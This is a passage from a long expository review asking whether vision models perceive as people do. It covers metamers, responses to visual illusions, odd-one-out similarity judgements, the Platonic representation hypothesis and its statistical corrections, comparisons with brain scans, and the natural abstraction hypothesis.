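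Models that are harder to fool do not necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Adversarially trained models did better than the others on both measures, but among 25 such models the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally hard to fool, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. That version removed fine detail before each reduction in resolution, which helped in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last ones. Accuracy on distorted pictures did not predict how recognisable a model's metamers were either.

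Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on other models. Like people, the other models failed to recognise most metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and the metamers they recognised best were usually the ones people recognised best. This suggests that many of a model's invariances are specific to that model and are not needed for recognising objects. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, because metamers from adversarially trained models were easier for both people and other models to recognise.

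People might have peculiar invariances too. Nobody can make human metamers in the same way, because that would require access to everything a person's visual system computes. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are not inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in models. They also suggest that brains may keep information about pose and lighting and represent it separately from the object's identity.

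Like the cat in elephant skin, these pictures would never occur naturally, so training on photographs hardly constrains how a network classifies them. A model can therefore group ordinary cats much as people do and still classify countless patches of noise as cats. Someone who only uses it to sort photographs may never notice, but a program searching for the picture that the model scores as most cat-like could return noise.

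Two papers from 2025 suggest that the problem persists in standard networks but depends partly on the search method. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* again found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable. Metamers that matched a photograph in several networks at once could look natural, as we would expect if each network's peculiarities cancel out. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* used a different method to find images that a network treats as equivalent. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised metamers, even though the images differed more from the original photographs. A network's invariances evidently include some sensible ones that the metamer method tends to miss. It is still unclear how the large vision-language models of 2026 would do on the human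 version of the test.

### A missing concept or a flaw in the model?

A model that responds to something people can't see may be making a mistake, or it may have a concept that people lack, like a bird that sees patterns people can't see in dark feathers. To tell which, Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce the feature, whether very different methods also detect it, and whether intervening on it has the effects we would expect if it were real.

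Nakkiran's adversarial examples look like flaws, since they did not fool even a new network of the same design trained on the same task. Most late-layer metamers of standard networks look like flaws for the same reason. The fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues look less like flaws. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the fixed-rule pictures, and those that learned most from the pictures were also the most easily fooled by the original network's adversarial examples. But all of these networks learned from the same collection of photographs by similar methods, so they could share a flaw that comes from the photographs or the methods.

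Changing a faint pattern in a photograph of a dog can change a network's answer, but this does not show whether the pattern comes from the dog or the camera. A better test would be to photograph the same dogs with different cameras, or before and after grooming. If the pattern changed with the dogs' coats, the network would have found a property of dogs that people overlook. If it changed only with the camera, the network would have learned to associate a property of photographs with the label "dog".

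## Do models see the illusions that people see?

In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a chessboard are the same grey, but the one in the shadow of a cylinder looks much lighter. The mistake is sensible because people usually care about the surface rather than the light, and a surface in shadow that sends as much light to the eye as one outside it must be paler. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, notes that most illusions arise in systems that get most things right most of the time. If a model that could have learned many different methods makes the same mistake as people, it may have learned a similar method.

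A model could also give the human answer by recalling text about a famous figure, or by coincidence, through a process unlike human vision. To test for recall, researchers remove or reverse the effect while keeping the figure recognisable. To test for coincidence, they try related pictures and retrain the network, since a process shared with humans should produce human-like errors on those pictures and persist after retraining.

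*Video DNNs see motion illusions* (2025) explains that the human visual system represents a picture as it physically is at early stages and as it appears to the viewer at later ones, so a model that works similarly should show the same change between its early and late layers.

### Networks that have read nothing

A network trained only on images or video can't recall what people have written about illusions. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, on about five hours of video from cameras on the caps of Disney World visitors. They then gave it 20 identical frames of the rotating snakes, a still picture of patterned rings that seem to turn.

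To measure the illusion, the researchers had PredNet predict the next few frames and used a program to track how the pattern shifted between them. The predicted rings turned in the direction that people see, including all four rings in one picture. PredNet predicted hardly any motion for similar rings that look still to people. The researchers took this as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors.

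Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the result with a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. But the network predicted no rotation in a greyscale version, where people still see the rings turn. They then trained ten new copies of PredNet on the same video, each starting from different random weights. The copies varied greatly in whether they predicted rotation in the coloured rings, and none predicted it in the greyscale ones. Training on greyscale video didn't help. When the pattern was only a black bar beside a blue one, three copies predicted motion to the right and three to the left.

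People also vary in what they see. In a study of an older illusion of this type, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it go the opposite way, or saw it alternate. But such variation less easily explains the failure in greyscale, and the copies that predicted video better tended to predict slightly less illusory motion. PredNet's original success therefore looks more like a coincidence than a result of learning to predict.

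Quite different mechanisms can also produce the same illusion. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, obtained the illusory rotation from an array of simple motion detectors whose output levels off. Their model had no adjustable settings. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten models that estimate motion, shifting the picture to imitate eye movements. Only one, with a design based on the primate visual system, partly reproduced the rotation, and it often got the direction wrong for red and green rings.

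The evidence that models and people make the same guess is somewhat better for lightness and colour. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three very small networks to correct photographs, one for noise, one for blur and one for the colour of the light. They then gave the networks illusions in which two identical patches look different because of their surroundings, and compared the output values for the two patches.

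The noise-removing network reproduced four of the five greyscale illusions. Of the other two networks, one reproduced three and the other four, but each reversed one. The effects could be large. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a colour illusion in which two patches both had a red value of 0.58 in the input, but 0.77 and 0.24 in the output of a restoration network.

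These networks had only learned to restore photographs, so their errors support the idea that illusions are by-products of useful processing. Using a pixel's neighbours helps a network correct noise, but in an illusion those neighbours cause the error. The match with people is easily lost, however. Finer patterns usually strengthen these illusions in people, but they weakened them in the noise-removing network. In a deeper version of that network, adding connections that skip layers mostly removed the greyscale illusions.

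### Recognising a famous figure

Vision-language models are trained on a great deal of text about illusions. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) reported that four early models mostly did not respond to illusions as people do. By late 2024 the leading models often did, and Ullman tested whether they were just recognising the figures.

Ullman took ten illusions and made a matching picture for each that lacked the effect, which he called an "illusion-illusion". In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but in Ullman's matching picture the lines were obviously different lengths. For the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as either animal, the matching picture was an ordinary duck. He also included simple control pictures. Ullman asked eight models a question about each picture and scored whether they answered as a person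 would.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the twins as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", this rose to all or nearly all of the twins. They even described some control pictures as illusions. The other five models did poorly on everything. The study used only ten illusions and no human participants, so it can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

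Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, ran a much larger test with 27 illusions and 15 models. In a typical original figure, the two things to compare are physically equal, such as two circles of the same size, and in the altered version they differ. The researchers also made both versions without the surrounding pattern that causes the illusion. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and a model had to get both right. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs.

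| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | No illusion pattern, original | No illusion pattern, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |

The circles look different to people, so GPT-5's 92% does not mean that it sees what people see. It seems to have learned the textbook answer that the circles are the same, and it gave this answer even when it was false. GPT-5 also missed about half of the real differences without the misleading pattern, so poor vision explains part of the failure. Wang and Wang (2026) describe the same bias in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, where models overwhelmingly called a classic illusion real whether or not the picture had been altered.

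Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's score on the altered figures by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. They conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But a model that merely switched from answering "same" to "different" would produce much the same result.

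### New drawings of old illusions

The models in that study date from 2025. Eiji Watanabe, who led the PredNet study, has since tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026). He used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion appeared in its usual form, in a reversed form, and as a control without the elements that cause it. If the usual form makes one of two lines look longer, or one of two circles look larger, the reversed form should have that effect on the other.

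For these two-sided illusions, the main measure is

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

calculated over the usual and reversed drawings together. A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5, and so does one that has memorised which line looks longer in the standard picture. A score above 0.5 means that the answers changed when the drawing was reversed.

When asked which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and it detected real differences of 10% almost perfectly. When the prompt stated that the lines were equal and then asked which looks longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer 87–89% of the time. That wording invites the model to pick a side, so D is the better measure. With extended reasoning, Sonnet's average D was 0.85. It reached 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer and checker-shadow illusions but only 0.46 for the Ponzo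 illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. Haiku without extended reasoning averaged 0.55, hardly better than chance.

However, the models still relied partly on recall. The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs whose gaps suggest a triangle. If the notches face outwards, people see no triangle, but the models reported one 90–100% of the time. They also gave the illusion answer to nearly all the controls for three other figures, including a false spiral. If we count only effects that depended on the drawing, Sonnet with extended reasoning showed 16 of the 25 illusions.

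Even these 16 may not involve similar perception. Reversing a drawing rules out memory of a particular picture, but not knowledge of a rule such as "a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger". Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot separate perception from knowledge of how people describe such figures. The study also had no human participants, so the expected answers come from earlier research.

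The rotating snakes illusion is a good reason to take this alternative seriously. Sonnet with extended reasoning named the correct direction in 99% of the answers that gave one, although it had received only a single still image and had no eye movements. It also said that the control rings, which look still to people, were rotating. It most likely recognised the figure and worked out the direction from the order of light and dark. A model could do the same for the other illusions. A stronger test would show both models and people a kind of illusion that no one has yet described.

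### One picture, two readings

Ambiguous figures have no correct answer to memorise, but a model's training data may still discuss the famous ones. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested five LLaVA-family models on both the duck-rabbit and 50 newly generated pictures that look like a duck one way up and a rabbit after a quarter turn. As the researchers rotated the new pictures, the models' answers switched from one animal to the other for 37–44 of them. Hints such as "It's Easter" also made the models more likely to answer "rabbit". But the hints had almost no effect when a picture showed only a duck, so the models were not just repeating them.

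People usually report one animal at a time when they look at the duck-rabbit, and so did the models. Near the angle where the two readings were balanced, the models gave only about 10% probability to answers naming more than one animal. They gave such answers at least 98% when a duck and a rabbit were pictured side by side, so a general reluctance to list two animals doesn't explain the result. This makes the resemblance to people less likely to be a coincidence. But people also switch between the two readings over time, which a test with a single answer can't measure.

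In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) searched one of these models for features associated with each reading. Features for both readings were active in the vision component for 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures. The model seems to select one reading later, in the part that produces language. The human-like report may therefore depend as much on how the model composes an answer as on how it processes the picture.

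People and models differ more clearly when they read ambiguous characters. The Japanese characters for "so" and "n" (ソ and ン) differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. In *Shape vs. Context*, Haraguchi (2026) blended them in 15 steps and compared how 30 people, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the results. People read one blend as "n" about half the time. Gemini read it as "n" in about 40% of its answers, and GPT-5.1 did so in none of its ten answers. Putting the character inside a word sometimes brought the models' answers closer to people's.

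### Judging distance in photographs

People also make systematic errors about ordinary scenes. They tend to judge distant things to be closer than they are, perhaps because they use what they have learned about typical scenes to fill in what a flat picture leaves out. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared these errors with those of 69 models that estimate distance from a single photograph. The models had learned from physical measurements or from the geometry of video and paired cameras, not from human judgements, so recall of human answers can't explain any similarity.

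About 3,000 people estimated the distance to marked points in 652 street scenes and 654 indoor scenes, with 16 points in each. For each picture, the researchers calculated how closely the human and model estimates agreed after removing the part that the true distances could explain. Like error consistency, this measures shared mistakes. Between two groups of people, the correlation was 0.94 for the street scenes and 0.96 for the indoor ones. Most models also correlated positively with people, but much more weakly.

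Some of this overlap may come from shared guesses, though a misleading slope or an unusually small car could fool almost any observer. In *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, a talk on the same comparison, Kubota and Fukiage (2026) reported that models became more similar to people as their accuracy rose, until they were about as accurate as people, and then became less similar. The best models' remaining errors resembled one another's more than people's, so they weren't just random noise. Models that made human-like errors on street scenes were only slightly more likely to do so indoors (a correlation of 0.28), so a model can evidently share people's guesses about one kind of scene without sharing them about another.

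## Do models judge the same things to be similar as people do?

A model can correctly name a cat, a fish and a fur hat but still treat the cat and the hat as the most similar pair, where a person might pair the cat with the fish. Naming tests don't reveal this difference because they use one picture at a time. Researchers instead compare how people and models judge the similarity of many objects.

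### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares a model's representations with a person's judgements. It turns each into a table of distances between every pair of objects, then measures how well the two tables agree. In this invented example, larger numbers mean that two objects are less alike.

| Pair | Person's rating | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
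| Cat and fish | 3 | 40 |
| Cat and fur hat | 8 | 12 |
| Fish and fur hat | 9 | 45 |

Researchers often compare only the order of the distances, since the person and the model use different scales. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank in one table and its rank in the other. The person and the model put the first two pairs in opposite order and agree on the last, so d is 1, 1 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse order.

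An ordinary correlation uses the distances themselves, and here it is −0.22. The person and the model agree moderately by one measure and not at all by the other. Three objects are too few for either number to mean much, but the choice of measure also matters in large studies, such as one with 1,854 objects and about 1.7 million pairs.

### Choosing the odd one out

Ratings have the drawback that people use scales differently. The odd-one-out task avoids this, because it asks only for a choice, and the third picture provides a context. A cat and a fish may belong together beside a hammer but not beside a dog. Over many such choices, the similarity of two objects is how often people keep them together. (The multi-view shape task had the same format, but it tested whether two pictures showed one object, so each question had a right answer.)

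The main collection of odd-one-out choices contains 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people, using THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes some typical results. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake as the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

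A model's score is the share of triplets on which it makes the same choice as a person. Guessing would score 33%. A perfect score is impossible because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. When researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, they found that the best possible predictor would match a person's choice only about 67% of the time.

### What predicted agreement in 2022

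*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found almost no relation, among the models of the time, between how accurately a model classified pictures and how human-like its similarities were. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out score was only 0.10. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and networks of different designs scored about the same if they had the same training objective.

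The training objective and the training pictures did affect how well models agreed with people. Among networks that learn by matching altered copies of a picture, those also trained to tell the copies apart from other pictures agreed with people more, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Models trained on captioned pictures or on very large labelled collections generally agreed with people most.

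The researchers then tested whether the models had the right information but gave it the wrong weight. They multiplied each representation by a matrix, which stretches some directions in the space and shrinks others. They chose the matrix to make people's choices as probable as possible, where the probability of keeping objects a and b together is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

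and S is the similarity of two objects after the stretching. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The matrix greatly improved agreement on objects that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also improved agreement with people who had done a quite different task, arranging pictures on a screen by similarity. The models therefore already contained much of the information behind human judgements, just as AlexNet computed more information about shape than it used.

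But reweighting did not close the whole gap. After reweighting, the models trained on captions or on the largest labelled collection all scored between 60% and 61.5%, although the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. The researchers concluded that even larger collections would probably not be enough. A statistical model fitted directly to people's choices reached about 64%, but it could only handle the objects it had been fitted to.

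Agreement also varied by concept. Food and animals were easy to recover from the models' representations, while sports equipment and royal objects were difficult, especially for models trained only on ImageNet. A tennis ball and a racket look very different, so a model may need captions or more varied pictures to learn that they belong together. When people clearly agreed about sports objects, the caption-trained models made almost no errors. But these models were among the worst on vehicles before reweighting.

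These models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared people's judgements with those of embedding models, which turn inputs into points so that software can search by similarity. The best text-only model agreed with people on fewer than 70% of comparisons, and models that handle both text and pictures generally agreed on fewer than 57%.

### Dogs, fish and trucks

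A single score combines easy distinctions with hard ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues separated them in their 2025 study of abstraction levels by collecting odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: objects from broadly different categories, objects from within one category, and two members of a category with one outsider. The table shows how often various vision models made the same choice as most people, before and after the training described below.

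| Triplet | Models before | Models after | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two members and an outsider | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were good at spotting the outsider, which is close to what classifiers learn to do, but much worse at broad categories. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 36%, hardly better than guessing, and its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

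The usual training loss helps explain this, because it depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a dog, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "wolf" or to "truck". A network may still learn that dogs are more like wolves than trucks, because dogs and wolves look alike, but the loss does not directly reward it for putting dogs nearer to fish than to trucks.

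The vision-language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models that had received the new training.

### Teaching a model to judge as people do

The human choices cover only 1,854 pictures, so a large model trained directly on them would memorise them and lose some of its other abilities. To bring models' judgments closer to people's, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead used the choices to build a teacher model, which then produced far more training data.

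The teacher was a large version of SigLIP. The researchers left the model itself unchanged and fitted only a transformation of its output,

x′ = Wx + b

where x is SigLIP's representation of a picture and W and b contain the adjustable numbers. A penalty kept W close to a uniform stretching, so that pictures that were close together before would usually remain so. The researchers also wanted the teacher to learn how divided people were about each triplet. They used a statistical model to estimate what share of people would make each choice, and trained the teacher to match those shares. It reached 61.7% on THINGS, where the ceiling in this study was 66.7%.

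Next, they ran the teacher on ImageNet's training pictures and sorted the results into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability for every possible choice.

Other models, the students, then learned to reproduce these probabilities. For each triplet, the student's loss is

sum of p × log(p / q)

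over the three choices, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher gives 67%, 24% and 9% and the student gives a third to each, the loss is about 0.27. It falls to zero when they match. Another penalty kept the students' weights from moving far from their original values.

After this training, the student models' choices on broad categories matched the majority human choice more often than one person's choices matched the majority of the others. Individual people have idiosyncrasies that a model trained on average judgements does not reproduce, so this result does not mean that the models understood the categories better than people.

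The students also became uncertain in more human-like ways. Before training, their uncertainty about broad categories had almost no relation to how long people took to choose. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5. In the students' representations, lizards moved closer to other animals and away from fruit. In a follow-up test on triplets where a student and an unaligned control model disagreed, every participant agreed with the student more often than with the control.

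The new training also improved ordinary performance. The researchers tested four models on ten collections of pictures, giving them one labelled example of each category. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. The retrained models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, as when a model learns a category from some breeds of dog and must recognise others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

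Some of these gains may come from SigLIP, because the students learned from a large and capable model as well as from human judgements. The researchers also trained the students to agree with people, so the agreement shows that these models can learn human categories, not that they would have reached them by themselves. The researchers point out that people's similarity judgements vary between cultures and contain mistakes, so perfect agreement may not be desirable.

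A similar approach has since worked on vision-language models. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 66 properties that other researchers had derived from the THINGS choices. The models' judgements became more like people's, and their representations became more like human brain activity that was not used in training.

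### The same choice for different reasons

To find out whether people and models make the same choices for the same reasons, Mahner and colleagues derived VGG-16's choices for 20 million triplets of pictures, covering the same 1,854 objects that people had judged. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict people's choices, and a separate set that would predict the network's. Each object scores zero or more on every dimension, and most scores are zero, so a dimension tends to correspond to one recognisable property.

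Describing people's choices required 68 dimensions, and describing the network's required 70. Two experts labelled the dimensions without knowing which came from people. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as being related to food. The network had some semantic dimensions too, but far more of its dimensions were visual or mixed visual and semantic properties. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captions, so captions seem to reduce the reliance on appearance without removing it.

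The human and VGG-16 distance tables had a moderate overall correlation of 0.55, but these differences can't be seen from that figure alone. Even dimensions that seemed to match often had different contents. For example, the network's animal dimension gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. They took the dimension with the largest effect as the main reason for the choice. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network chose the same odd one out for different reasons. Semantic dimensions dominated people's choices even more than they dominated the full set of human dimensions.

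VGG-16 is an old network, and what counts as "semantic" or "visual" is partly a matter of opinion, although an analysis based on text gave a similar result. People might also rely more on appearance when they recognise something quickly. But the finding explains why agreement on broad categories was so poor, since people group a dog with a fish mainly because of what they know about them.

### Do all good models converge?

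*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares models with one another and argues that their representations are becoming more alike as the models improve. The proposed explanation is that pictures and text are different views of one world, so models that learn from either should come to represent the same underlying reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

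Their evidence includes a comparison between vision models and language models. They took 1,024 pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and compared the resulting representations with a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each picture, it finds the ten pictures closest to it in the vision model. For the matching caption, it finds the ten closest captions in the language model. If the caption of a cat photograph has three neighbours that match the photograph's neighbours, the score for that item is 3/10. In general, the score is

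average over items of (number of shared neighbours) / k

where k is the number of neighbours considered. Better language models had higher scores with vision models, although the two kinds of model had learned from entirely different inputs.

### What shuffled captions reveal

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why a similarity score can rise with model size even if the representations are unrelated.

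One reason is width, the number of values in a representation. Suppose that a vision model and a language model each produce thousands of numbers for every item, but we have only 1,024 items. Some of the vision model's numbers will rise and fall with some of the language model's by luck. For unrelated representations with standardised, independent values, the expected total of the squared covariances is

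d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths and n is the number of items. Measures that compare whole representations, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), inherit this problem, and their chance level grows roughly with width divided by the number of items. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), about 1% in this case, whatever the width.

The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, whereas models with 24 and 40 layers give 960. The highest of 960 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144, even if all the scores are due to chance.

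Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that a cat photograph might be paired with the caption of a bridge. This destroys any real relation but leaves the widths and depths as they were. They repeat the whole comparison on many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

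or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A raw score of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.18, so two results that looked very different are almost equal.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore agree more about which items are close together, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the models' width and depth. The models did not agree on the distances between close items either. The researchers call their narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things.

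*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with CKA. Among the language models tested, randomly initialised networks scored 0.86 with one another, while trained ones scored 0.61, so a high score evidently does not require the networks to have learned anything.

### Structure or geometry?

Gröger and colleagues compare two measures that differ in two ways at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is exact distances rather than the global scale.

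They needed a global measure that ignores distances, and chose one based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. After the shuffling correction, this score also rose with model ability, and it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours across the 204 pairs.

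You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. Each link received the weight

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after adjustment for overall scale, and τ sets how much disagreement is acceptable. With τ at 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. At that setting, the local measure kept 39% of its original score and the global one 35%. With τ at 0.01, both kept less than 6%, and the trend with model ability became weaker as the requirement became stricter.

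Their argument about distances is convincing, but the spanning tree is less global than it seems. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) measured the overlap and found that the tree score mostly repeats the score for single nearest neighbours. The near-perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence that models share a large-scale structure.

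Even agreement about neighbours depends on how many items are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to a million and found that the link between agreement and language ability weakened. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the fall in overlap to keeping the number of neighbours fixed as the set grew. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a picture of a cat may include most of the other cats. In a set of a million, the ten nearest may differ only in the angle of the cat's head, which a caption would rarely mention.

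The captions matter for the same reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But vision models still agree with language models much less than with other vision models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that the gap in similarity judgements between vision and text models was about three times as large as the gap between models of the same kind.

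### A comparison with human brains

Brain scans let researchers compare people's representations without asking for judgements. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used recordings from eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They built a separate representation for each person, then tried to rotate one person's representation onto another's without using any pictures that both had seen. A rotation preserves every distance, so it can align two representations only if they have much the same geometry.

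They tested the rotations on 515 pictures that everyone had seen. After rotation, one person's response to a picture was closest to the other's response to the same picture 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The correlation between two people's distance tables averaged 0.63, despite the noise in brain scans. People therefore seem to share a good deal of geometry as well as neighbours.

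The researchers also used vision models as a common space, predicting each model's representation of a picture from people's brain responses. This method identified the right picture only 44–48% of the time. But the distance tables agreed slightly better than with direct rotation, at 0.67–0.73, so the models seem to preserve the broad arrangement of people's responses while losing details that identify individual pictures.

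*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that models with very different designs, objectives and training data fitted the human visual cortex about equally well, so the fit does not tell us which model is most like a brain. When the researchers predicted brain responses from weighted combinations of a model's values, the best models did at least as well as another person's brain. This method can use the relevant information in a model and ignore the rest. A good fit therefore shows that a model contains the information, but does not show that the information is as important in the model as it is in people.

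### Does agreement among models mean agreement with people?

Two models that both agree closely with people must also agree with each other. If each model's distance table has a correlation of 0.9 with people's, the correlation between the two models must be at least 0.62. If each has a correlation of only 0.55 with people's, the figure for VGG-16, the correlation between the models could be negative. As we would expect, models with different objectives had dissimilar representations before the training by Muttenthaler and colleagues, and became much more alike as they learned human categories.

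Models can agree with one another and still disagree with people, because they can share a bias. If every model put cats nearer to fur hats than to fish, for example, the models would agree on this but differ from people. All the networks that Mahner and colleagues examined gave appearance more weight than people do. Models trained on the same pictures also tend to make the same mistakes on distorted images.

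The evidence for convergence is also strongest where models already disagreed least with people. The mutual nearest neighbours score counts only the closest items. A cat's ten nearest neighbours will probably be other cats and similar animals, so the score hardly depends on whether a fish is nearer to the cat than a hat is. But the vision models got broad relations of this kind wrong.

Agreement between vision and language models is somewhat better evidence that models judge similarity as people do than agreement among vision models, because language models learn from what people write. As vision models come to place the same things close together as language models do, they probably also become more like people in this respect. But all these comparisons use natural pictures. Metamers are a stricter test, because a model can place a cat correctly among thousands of photographs and still represent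 a patch of noise in almost the same way as the cat.

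## When can one mind's concepts be translated into another's?

Two minds can make exactly the same predictions about the world even if their internal models have nothing in common, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. If this happened often, even perfect agreement between a person and a vision model on every label and similarity judgement would not show that they shared concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, such cases should be rare, at least for concepts that are useful for prediction. A theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which one mind's concept can always be worked out from another's.

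### Three claims in one hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, set out the hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He defines an abstraction as a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant to things far away in space or time and drops the rest. A metal gear contains a huge number of atoms, but we only need its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them will get the same speed every time.

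The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: minds of many different designs learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's main reason for the first claim is chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, even a tiny uncertainty about their starting positions grows until an observer can no longer predict where any of them will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these help predict the distant future, whatever the design of the mind making the prediction.

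Some of these claims could be true and others false. The world might have compact summaries that people mostly don't use, or people might use them while machines find others that work as well. Convergence is the claim that researchers can test most directly with vision models, but it is about internal structure, not behaviour. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions, but Wentworth replied that this would not be enough. By this standard, shared errors and shared odd-one-out choices are only indirect evidence of convergence.

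### One set of concepts or a pool to choose from

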